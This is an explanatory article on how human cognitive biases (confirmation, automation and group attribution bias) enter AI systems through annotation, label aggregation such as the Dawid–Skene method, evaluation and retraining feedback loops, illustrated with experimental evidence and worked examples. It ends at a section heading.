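# How human cognitive biases enter AI systems through labelling, evaluation and oversight

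## The three biases and where human judgement enters an AI system

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge in ways the evidence does not support. Such biases matter for artificial intelligence because most AI systems depend on human judgement at several points. People label the examples from which a model learns, decide whether its output is good enough to release, and accept or overrule its recommendations once it is in use. A mistaken judgement at any of these points can carry over into the system or into a decision about someone.

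Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Group attribution bias is the tendency to treat what is true of an individual as true of their whole group. It includes favouring one's own group and seeing other groups as uniform. Google's machine-learning course lists all three among the human biases that can distort a model's data. Psychologists described these biases much earlier, and mostly defined them more narrowly than engineers now do.

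### Confirmation bias

The psychologist Peter Wason gave the classic demonstration in 1960. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. Many participants guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and then proposed 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24, and each time Wason said yes. His rule was any three numbers in ascending order, so no triple that followed their guess could show that it was too narrow. A triple that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would have shown this. Only six of the 29 announced the right rule at their first attempt.

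This is not clearly a bias. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing the cases one expects to fit is often a sensible way to check a hypothesis, and that it fails in Wason's task because the true rule is much broader than the guess. In his 1998 review, Raymond Nickerson used "confirmation bias" more broadly, for partiality in how people interpret evidence as well as how they look for it. He stressed that it is usually unwitting, unlike a lawyer's deliberate effort to build a case.

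Google's course applies the idea to the people who build models. Its example is a developer who had a bad encounter with a toy poodle as a child and is now training a model to predict aggression in dogs. While preparing the data, the developer unconsciously drops the features that suggest that small breeds are docile.

### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" came from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it in *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of pilots of highly automated aircraft, to describe errors people make when they use a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error means acting on a machine's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, although other instruments showed it.

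People who watch dials for an hour miss things even without an automated aid, so it was unclear whether the aid contributed to the omissions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to hold a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

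Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (A line in Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, which does not fit her own mean. The figure should be 59%, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published article, gives the matching 41% error rate.)

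The aid helped overall, which accounts of the experiment often leave out. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who did not. Skitka's averages imply that students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Automation bias can therefore be large even when the machine improves results on average. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop improving results once it failed on about one event in five. They probably would not hold exactly, since people may watch a bad aid more closely.

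The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain their errors well. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought that it often gave wrong instructions tended to make fewer (−0.44). These correlations are suggestive at best, because they come from 39 people who answered the questions after the flights.

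The participants were undergraduates with minutes of training and nothing at stake, but professional pilots did no better in one respect. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down on the false message, yet on a questionnaire afterwards the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when describing how they had reached a decision, tended to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. Asking operators whether they checked a machine's output may therefore not reveal whether they did.

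### Group attribution bias

Psychologists use the term "group attribution error" for two separate findings. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had participants read about one welfare recipient who made a poor impression. They told some participants that her time on welfare was typical, and others that she had been on it far longer than normal. Both groups came away with a harsher view of welfare recipients in general, and being told that she was unusual made little or no difference.

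Scott Allison and David Messick, who named the group attribution error in 1985, studied how people infer the attitudes of a group's members from the group's decisions. They told participants about public decisions that a lone leader had made without a vote, that about half the voters had backed, or that more than 90% had backed. Participants inferred citizens' attitudes from the outcome in all three cases, although only the last is good evidence of what individual citizens think. In later work, Allison and his colleagues found that the error was stronger for groups that people saw as unlike their own, and weak or absent for their own group.

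Google defines "group attribution bias" more broadly. Its definition includes the first of these errors as well as in-group bias (a preference for people who share one's own group or characteristics) and out-group homogeneity bias (the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than they are). Google illustrates the last two with two developers of a résumé-screening model, who assume that graduates of their own academy are better qualified and that everyone who did not attend such an academy lacks the skill. The broader definition is more useful for tracing errors into AI systems, because annotators' favouritism and stereotypes damage labels in much the same way. However, the experiments of 1980 and 1985 support only part of it.

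### What the terms leave out

"Bias" has another meaning in statistics, where it is the difference between the average value of an estimate over many samples and the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense, even if nobody's judgement is at fault. Conversely, if half of a group of annotators are too harsh and the other half are too lenient by the same amount, each annotator has a cognitive bias, but their average rating may have no statistical bias.

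Anchoring is the tendency for the first value or answer a person sees to pull their later judgement towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. People who saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the share of African countries in the United Nations, while people who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%. A number can have this effect even if it has no authority and does not come from a machine. When a model's suggestion sways a person, anchoring and automation bias may both contribute. An experiment can separate them only if it also shows people the same suggestion from a source other than a machine.

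Complacency occurs when people detect a system's faults less well than they do when performing the task by hand. It is a failure of monitoring, whereas automation bias appears in the decisions people make. The two are hard to tell apart in omission errors, and some researchers treat them as overlapping forms of one problem.

Writers on AI policy often use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as the tendency of users to over-rely on AI systems. Google's course defines it as a preference for automated results whatever their error rate. Its example is a factory whose engineers were eager to deploy a fault-detecting model that did worse than the human inspectors. Neither definition includes the important requirement that the person had evidence that the machine was wrong in the case at hand.

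### Weak and strong automation bias

A pilot who follows a wrong instruction while a gauge contradicts it may never have looked at the gauge, or may have read it and followed the computer anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first case weak automation bias and treats it as negligence. It calls the second strong automation bias and treats it as an unwarranted transfer of trust. In both cases, the contrary evidence must be accessible, meaning that a person with the right training could have recognised it with reasonable effort. A pilot who makes the same mistake when nothing contradicts the computer has made an error but has not shown automation bias. The same is true of an operator whose workload left no realistic chance to check.

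Skitka tested which of the two caused the commission errors in her simulator. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a cockpit computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. The averages for similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor were −0.01 and 0.04. When they could see both sources, students mostly followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look, which is the weak form.

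The inference is reasonable, though real operators rarely get a printed reliability figure beside each instrument. In the car and reactor scenarios, students also leaned towards whichever source called for action. The aid in the simulator consistently prompted people to act, so some of the commission errors may reflect a preference for acting over waiting.

There is also evidence for the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and co-workers (2024) in which players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who had correctly judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to cooperate. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

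A sceptic can reply that people who defer to a machine may simply have little confidence in their own view, in which case deferring is sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the applicant is a gig worker and that the scoring system learned from data with few gig workers in it, but still follows the system's high-risk label because it has usually been right. Low confidence does not excuse that decision, since the officer had a specific reason to doubt the system on this applicant. The answer works for cases like this one. In many others, though, a person has only a hunch to set against a machine with a good record, and there the sceptic seems to me to be right.

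### When following the machine is reasonable

Take a moderator and a model who each judge whether a post is abusive, yes or no. The moderator is right 55% of the time and the model 75%, and their errors are independent. On a two-way question they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong:

- the model is right and the moderator wrong in 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.3375 of cases;
- the moderator is right and the model wrong in 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.1375 of cases.

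They therefore disagree in 47.5% of cases, and the model is right in about 71% of those (0.3375/0.475). In general, if the model is right with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*, the fraction of disagreements in which the model is right is *m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]. This exceeds one half whenever *m* is greater than *h*.

The conclusion does not depend on the errors being independent, which is a strong assumption. With the same two accuracies, the model is right in at least 64% of disagreements however the errors are related, and in all of them if the moderator is never right when the model is wrong. A moderator who knows only the two average accuracies should therefore defer to the model whenever they disagree. Refusing to defer would be the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

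However, people usually know more than the averages. Suppose that on posts in a particular dialect the model is right 40% of the time and the moderator 70%. By the same formula, the model is now right in only 22% of disagreements, so a moderator who recognises the dialect but still defers to the model makes a mistake that doesn't show in the overall figures. Following the machine is a bias only when available evidence should have changed the decision. At least one of the two is right in about 89% of all cases, so a moderator who could use such evidence to choose correctly every time they disagreed would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the model.

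Skitka's simulator meets this standard unusually well, because the students knew that the gauges were never wrong. The aided students tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just as difficult, so any attention they saved by not checking the gauges had no measurable benefit elsewhere. This weakens the defence that they needed that attention for the joystick.

### One tool from labelling to retraining

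Human judgement enters an AI system at more points than the moderator's review. Suppose the company that runs this discussion site is building its abuse-flagging tool from scratch, and its archive contains a post under a football report that reads "you people never learn".

In the first stage, labelling, managers write guidelines defining abuse, and annotators apply them to thousands of archived posts. The guidelines cannot settle every case. An annotator may read the same post as banter if they think the writer is a rival fan, or as a threat if they think the writer belongs to a group with a reputation for hostility. Group attribution bias can therefore affect the label, and confirmation bias can keep the annotator from reading the rest of the thread. If the company uses an older model to propose labels first (pre-annotation), automation bias and anchoring can also influence the annotator.

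In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. No one judges individual posts at this point, but developers choose which posts to include, how to settle disagreements between annotators, and which odd-looking labels to throw out as mistakes. A developer who already believes that certain users are abusive may throw out labels that suggest otherwise, much as in Google's poodle example.

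To evaluate the model, the company sets aside some labelled posts and counts how often the model's output matches the labels. The company treats these labels as the correct answers, or ground truth. If the same annotators produced them under the same guidelines, the evaluation counts repeating the annotators' error on the football post as correct and avoiding it as a mistake. Evaluators may also judge a sample of the model's decisions directly, usually with the model's verdict in view. Someone then has to decide how confident the model must be before it flags a post.

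Once the tool is deployed, moderators operate it. The model flags the football post, and a moderator decides whether to remove it. A moderator makes a commission error by removing a harmless post because the tool flagged it, when the thread shows that it was a joke between friends. A moderator makes an omission error by leaving up an abusive post that was on screen but that the tool did not flag. If moderators never see unflagged posts, the abuse still stays up, but the fault lies in how the company arranged the work. A moderator may also trust a flag more when it fits a belief about the writer's group, which researchers call selective adherence.

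Some months later, the company retrains the model on recent posts, using the moderators' decisions as the new labels. The football post now counts as abuse confirmed by a person. If the moderator confirmed it only because the model had flagged it, the new model learns from the old model's guess, recorded as a human judgement.

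## How a shared human error passes through averaging, training and retraining

Companies that label data usually ask several annotators to judge the same post and keep the majority's answer. This works well if the annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose five people label each post as abusive or harmless, and each is wrong on a random 20% of posts. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are, and the probability of that is

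10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Voting has cut the error from 20% to 5.8%. With eleven annotators it would fall to 1.2%.

Suppose some harmless posts contain slang that annotators associate with violent fans, and each annotator mistakes such a post for abuse 70% of the time. Replacing 0.2 with 0.7 and 0.8 with 0.3 in the calculation gives a majority that is wrong on 83.7% of these posts. Adding annotators makes this worse, and with eleven the majority is wrong on 92.2%. The annotators all react to the same cue, even without seeing each other's labels, and voting strengthens whichever answer most of them lean towards.

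The overall error rate can hide this. If one post in ten contains the slang, a majority vote of five annotators is wrong on 13.6% of all posts and a majority vote of eleven on 10.3%, so the larger panel looks better. But the slang posts account for 62% of the errors with five annotators and 90% with eleven.

### Why agreement does not reveal the error

Companies often check their labels by measuring how far the annotators agree. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

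κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of annotators, even if some have skipped items. Neither measure compares the annotators' labels with the correct answers.

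Suppose two annotators each mislabel posts with probability *p*, independently, and half the posts are abusive. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Chance agreement is one half, so kappa is (1 − 2*p*)². This is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*, so two annotators who are wrong on 90% of posts have the same kappa, 0.64, as two who are wrong on 10%.

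A low kappa is still a useful warning, because it suggests that annotators are guessing or that the guidelines are unclear. But a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. If the company responds to disagreement by adding a rule that the slang counts as abuse, kappa will rise even though the labels get worse.

### The Dawid–Skene method

A simple vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to weight them by reliability. They wanted to recover patients' true answers from recorded ones, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, and their method has since become a standard tool for combining labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips for viewers' boredom and engagement, sets out the procedure:

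1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from everyone's labels.
2. Treat those labels as correct and work out each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until a stopping rule is met, such as a fixed number of rounds.

Each annotator's error rates form a table called a confusion matrix, which records how often that person gives each label to items of each true class. If five annotators are each 80% accurate and the two classes are equally common, a four-to-one vote gives odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, that the majority's label is correct, which is a probability of about 98%.

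The method has an advantage over voting when annotators err in different ways, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for that case. If one annotator has misread the instructions and labels nearly everything backwards, the method can use that person's votes as evidence for the opposite label.

Its assumptions are strict, though. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model assumes that annotators behave the same way throughout, that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and that their response to an item depends only on its true label. The slang posts break the last two assumptions. A harmless post has the same true label with or without the slang, but annotators mislabel the slang version far more often, and they tend to make this error on the same posts.

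The method cannot detect a shared error from the labels alone, because it judges each annotator's reliability by how often they agree with the others. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls it "a popularity contest for labels". On 53% of the slang posts, at least four of the five annotators will choose the wrong label. If the method has estimated each annotator's accuracy at 80%, it will give that wrong label a probability of at least 98%.

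The method can also penalise the only annotator who is right. Suppose 20% of the archive consists of harmless slang posts, which four annotators label abusive and a fifth labels harmless. All five label the other posts correctly. The method will estimate that the four are 100% accurate and the fifth is 80% accurate, when the reverse is true.

Some later models also account for each item's difficulty. In GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* also describes, the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the item's easiness. A negative β would describe the slang posts, since it makes able annotators more likely to be wrong than right. With two classes, however, reversing both the sign of β and the item's true label fits the votes equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the votes whether nearly everyone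 labelled an easy post correctly or a misleading one incorrectly.

Checking for a shared error requires labels from a source that does not share it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene method to combine two language models' classifications of programmers' comments, with starting values set from 400 human-labelled examples. This is better than starting from the models' agreement alone, but it still assumes that the two models err independently, which is doubtful because such systems usually learn from much of the same text. The human labels would also help little if the people who wrote them had been misled by the same cue as the models.

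### What a classifier learns from such labels

After the five-person vote, 83.7% of the labels on slang posts are wrong. A classifier that can recognise the slang will match the most labels if it calls every slang post abusive, so training turns the annotators' strong tendency to mislabel these posts into a fixed rule.

A classifier that follows this rule scores higher than a perfect one on a test set labelled in the same way. Suppose one post in ten contains the slang, and one classifier wrongly calls all those posts abusive while another is right about every post. Both are correct on the other 90% of posts, where 94.2% of the labels are accurate. The first classifier matches 93.2% of the test labels and the second matches 86.4%, although their true accuracies are 90% and 100%. A company that chose between them by test score would therefore choose the worse one.

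In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured a similar effect with real people and a real network. They showed each of 50 participants 100 arrays of twelve faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-classification network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of 300 new arrays as "more sad".

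When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on the correct labels, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias. They then trained it on two artificial sets of labels with the same three-point bias as the participants' answers. The network reproduced the bias without enlarging it when the labels were otherwise correct, but answered "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

The reason is similar to the one for majority voting. If the faces give no clue to the label, the best strategy is to always choose the more common answer, which matches 53% of the labels. The participants were right only 63% of the time, so their answers fell between uninformative and fully accurate. A small shared bias can therefore grow more in training when the labels are noisy.

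The network was right on 66% of the new arrays, slightly better than the participants' 63%. Training had removed some of their random mistakes but enlarged the one they shared, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could reasonably have called the network an improvement. It scored 69% against labels like the participants', three points above its true accuracy.

The participants' bias towards answering "more sad" was also partly a warm-up effect. They gave that answer 57% of the time in the first block of trials and 52% afterwards. The network was trained on all the answers pooled together, including the more biased ones from the first block.

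Cleaner labels may not solve the whole problem. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) agrees that models often exaggerate the biases of the people who produced their data, but it also points to biases that probably did not come from human data, such as language models' preference for text written by language models.

### Retraining on labels that people have checked

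The moderation company now uses its model to suggest labels, has people check them, and trains the next model on the result. A short equation can show how an error might build up over repeated rounds. Let *e* be the share of the current model's suggestions that contain the shared error, and *e′* the share for the next model:

*e′* = *g*[*a*·*e* + (1 − *a*)·*h*]

People accept a share *a* of the suggestions without checking them, and those labels contain the error at the model's rate, *e*. They judge the rest for themselves and make the error at their unaided rate, *h*. The expression in brackets is the share of biased labels in the new training data, and *g* is the factor by which training enlarges or reduces it. This is an illustrative model, not a measurement of any real system.

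If *g* × *a* is less than 1, the error settles at *g*(1 − *a*)*h* / (1 − *g* × *a*). The table uses *h* = 0.10 and *g* = 1.2. The first model is trained only on unaided labels and has an error of 12%.

| Suggestions accepted unchecked (*a*) | After 5 retrainings | After 10 retrainings | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 60% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 80% | 21% | 28% | 60% |
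| 90% | 25% | 43% | 100% |

Raising unchecked acceptance from 60% to 80% increases the long-run error from about 17% to 60%. Above 83%, *g* × *a* exceeds 1 and the error grows until it affects every suggestion. But the error builds up slowly. At 80% acceptance, it takes 17 retrainings to get halfway from 12% to 60%, and a company might well change its data, guidelines or model before then.

The result depends heavily on *g*. If *g* is 1, the error settles at 10%, the same as for unaided people, as long as people check at least some of the suggestions. If *g* is 0.9 and people accept 80% unchecked, it settles at about 6%, lower than people manage alone. In this model, careless checking leaves the error above 10% in the long run only when training also amplifies it.

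There is no good reason to think that *g* is constant. Glickman and Sharot's network left a three-point lean unchanged when the labels were otherwise clean, but enlarged it to 15 points when the labels came from people. These figures suggest that amplification depends on how noisy the labels are, though they can't be put directly into the equation because the lean they measure is not the same quantity as *e*. The equation also assumes that each model learns only from the latest labels. Keeping older, unaided labels in the training set has much the same effect as lowering *a*.

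Some developers now leave people out of the labelling step. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys active learning, in which a system repeatedly chooses examples, obtains labels for them and retrains. A language model can help the human annotator in this cycle or replace them. Full replacement corresponds to *a* = 1, where the equation no longer includes the human error rate, and each round multiplies the existing error by *g*. However, the survey cites one system, FreeAL, that improved its performance without any human supervision, which suggests that *g* is not always above 1.

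Active learning can also miss shared errors, because it often requests labels for the examples the model is least certain about. A model that has learned to treat the slang as abuse will be confident about the slang posts, so people who might correct it will rarely see them.

### Whether people learn the error from the model

The equation treats *h*, people's own error rate, as fixed. Several experiments suggest that working with a biased model can raise it.

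In the next stage of Glickman and Sharot's experiment, 50 new participants judged arrays of faces alone and then worked through 300 more with the network. On each array they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They switched on 33% of the arrays where the network disagreed with them. Their first answers are better evidence of whether they had learned anything than their switches, because they gave them before seeing the network's. The share of first answers that were "more sad" was 49.9% at the start, averaged 56.3% while they worked with the network, and reached 61.4% in the last block.

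Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. A second group studied the original participants' answers and then judged new arrays, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time. A third group did not reliably change how often they answered "more sad" when they saw the second group's answers (50.6% before and 51.5% during). When they disagreed with an answer they were shown, they switched only 11% of the time.

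This comparison is not quite like for like, since the network leaned much further towards "more sad" than the second group did. Two further conditions help to separate the strength of the lean from the effect of the word "AI":

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block | Switched when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
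| Network | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |

Both the source of the answers and their label affected participants' judgement. The network's answers had less influence when participants thought they came from a person, and ordinary human answers shifted participants' judgement when they were thought to come from a machine. The label had more effect than the source on whether participants decided to switch.

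People can learn accuracy as well as bias from an algorithm. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 before. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot found that both algorithms had shifted their judgement equally.

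The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing images of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of those images. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing them and 38% afterwards. The rate did not rise in a control group who saw abstract patterns instead.

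These experiments test the steps of a loop but do not run it repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the judgements shifted by the first, and they leave open how long the shift lasts.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested how people perform immediately after an AI's help is withdrawn. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictitious disease from whichever colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 images and wrong advice on the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. People without the AI misclassified those ten images only about 6% of the time.

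In the second experiment, participants with the AI's help misjudged 35% of these images. After the researchers removed the AI, the same people still misjudged 18% of new images of this type, compared with 5% for people who had never had its help. The AI had never advised them on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, but they tended to classify those in the direction of its error too. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed. Another group in that experiment first did the task alone and got only 7% wrong, which shows they could do it, but their error rate also rose to 37% once the AI began advising them.

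Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned a new rule from the AI, or they may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again. The results for images with equal numbers of cells support the first explanation, because inattention alone would not obviously make people's answers more like the AI's. In the third experiment, 81% of participants reported noticing mistakes in the AI's advice, so at least some of those who copied its error probably knew it could be wrong.

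Vicente and Matute have since repeated the result in the third experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). In it, 243 people did a similar task, but this time the AI was wrong on images with 60% dark cells. After the AI was removed, people who had used it without a warning misjudged 24% of these images, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The replication is useful, but it comes from the same laboratory and uses almost the same task. In both papers, people worked without the AI immediately after working with it, so the data do not show that the influence is long-term, as the 2023 paper claims.

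A different group, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), reported related evidence in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. Across four experiments, 782 people chose character traits that fitted their first impression of strangers' faces. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped than they were without advice. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes removed and even reversed the original bias, though this advice spread less effectively. Participants chose with the advice in front of them, so the study supports the idea that biased advice amplifies bias but does not show that the effect outlasts the advice.

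If people's own error rate, *h*, does rise, the retraining equation gives a higher long-run error than the table shows. The long-run error is proportional to *h* as long as *g* × *a* stays below 1, so at 60% unchecked acceptance, doubling *h* from 10% to 20% would double the long-run error from 17% to 34%.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of question. The correlation between them was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards, whereas it should have risen if people were absorbing the models' biases. The paper cautions that the mix of questions may have changed, so the drop is weak evidence that people resisted the models' influence. The high earlier figure is more informative, because those forecasters could not have copied ChatGPT. The paper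 attributes it to the models having inherited errors people were already making. A forecaster who consults such a model may then take its agreement as independent support for a mistake that both learned from the same sources.

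## Annotators' expectations and beliefs about groups in training labels

Annotators can make the same error even before a model exists to suggest it. When the discussion site labels its first archive, its managers decide how to word the instructions, which posts to include and what annotators see beside each post. These choices can lead annotators to expect a particular answer. Annotators also have their own expectations about the people who write the posts and the people the posts describe.

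### Instructions and examples

Annotators tend to imitate the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) call this instruction bias and measured it in 14 datasets used to test how well models understand English. The crowdworkers (people paid by the task online) were mostly writing questions, not rating anything, and their instructions usually contained fewer than 20 examples. Parmar and colleagues found the most common word pattern in each set of examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, 72.7% of the examples shared one pattern, and 60.5% of the collected questions repeated it. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name in nearly the same words, and so did about 59% of the workers' questions.

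These counts don't prove imitation, because some patterns are the natural way to ask a question, as "how long" is for most people who want to know a duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected new questions from ten graduate students, using instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the students had examples and in 38% when they did not. For "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. More than half of the "how long" questions would probably have appeared anyway, whereas the examples seem to account for most of the "What is the name" questions. Ten students are a small sample, but both patterns were more common with examples.

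A model can look better than it is when its test questions follow the same pattern as its training questions. Parmar and colleagues trained a small language model only on questions that fitted the pattern, and it averaged 55.9 out of 100 on new questions that also fitted and 42.2 on others. The gap shrank to four points when they trained it on all the questions, and to about one and a half points with a larger model, so the overestimate is modest under ordinary training.

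Writing questions is a different task from rating posts, so these numbers do not carry over directly, but the same risk applies. If every example of abuse in the site's guidelines contains football slang, annotators may conclude that they should look for slang.

### Context that reveals the expected answer

Information beside a text can also influence its label. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration, taken from election manifestos. They attached party names at random and left some statements without a name, so a consistent difference between parties must come from the name and not from the wording. Coders were more likely to classify a statement as pro-immigration if it carried the Greens' name. The names of mainstream parties had no detectable effect.

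Coders chose the anti-immigration category less often when they saw the name of a populist radical right party, although anyone expecting hostility from the party should have chosen it more often. Perhaps they compared the statement with what they expected from such a party, so an ordinary complaint about immigration seemed mild. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a source affect labels, but not that they always move labels towards the expected answer. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with language models as the coders and found that the party names affected the models' labels too.

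Using the party's name to interpret a statement can sometimes be reasonable. A vague sentence about "managing arrivals" can mean different things from different parties, and a party's record is evidence of what it meant. But this becomes a problem when someone uses the labels to measure that record. Suppose a party makes 100 statements, of which 45 clearly favour immigration, 30 clearly oppose it and 25 are ambiguous. If coders already believe the party is pro-immigration and count every ambiguous statement as favourable for that reason, their belief raises the reported share in favour from 60%, the share among the clear statements, to 70%.

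### Records that exist only where someone looked

Some labels come from records made for other purposes. A developer who wants to predict crime may use arrests as ground truth, but arrests depend on where police choose to look. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, and 100 people in each commit an offence in a year. Police arrest 40 of them in the district they patrol heavily and 10 in the other. A model trained on these arrests will rate residents of the first district as four times as risky, although residents of both offend at the same rate. Every label is correct about whether police made an arrest, so checking the labels against the files would reveal no errors.

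A controlled experiment on arrest records is hard to find, but hate-speech datasets have a similar problem that is easier to measure. Fewer than 3% of posts on Twitter are hateful, so labelling a random sample wastes most of the annotators' time. Many researchers have therefore collected only posts containing words on a list of known slurs and insults. As Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, such a dataset cannot include hate expressed in other words. Much like Wason's participants, researchers who use this method can discover that some posts with slurs are harmless, but not that their list is too narrow.

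Rahman and colleagues trained several models on five existing datasets and used the models to score a large random sample of tweets. They then sent annotators a random selection of the tweets that at least one model had scored above a threshold. For every 100 hateful tweets with a listed word, they found about 15 without one. Four earlier datasets built from word lists had no hateful tweets without a listed word.

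They also trained a language model, BERT, on most of the new dataset and tested it on the rest. Their figures imply that it found 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a listed word, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selective collection, because BERT was trained on the broader dataset and hate without slurs may be harder to recognise. But a test set built from the word list would have left out the tweets on which the model did worst. The new dataset probably has gaps too, because the models used to select its tweets were trained on earlier datasets, most of them built from word lists.

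Selective collection can also tie a label to particular people. Rahman and colleagues note that a single user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in one widely used dataset. A model trained on it may learn that person's writing style and little about racism.

### Labels on African American English

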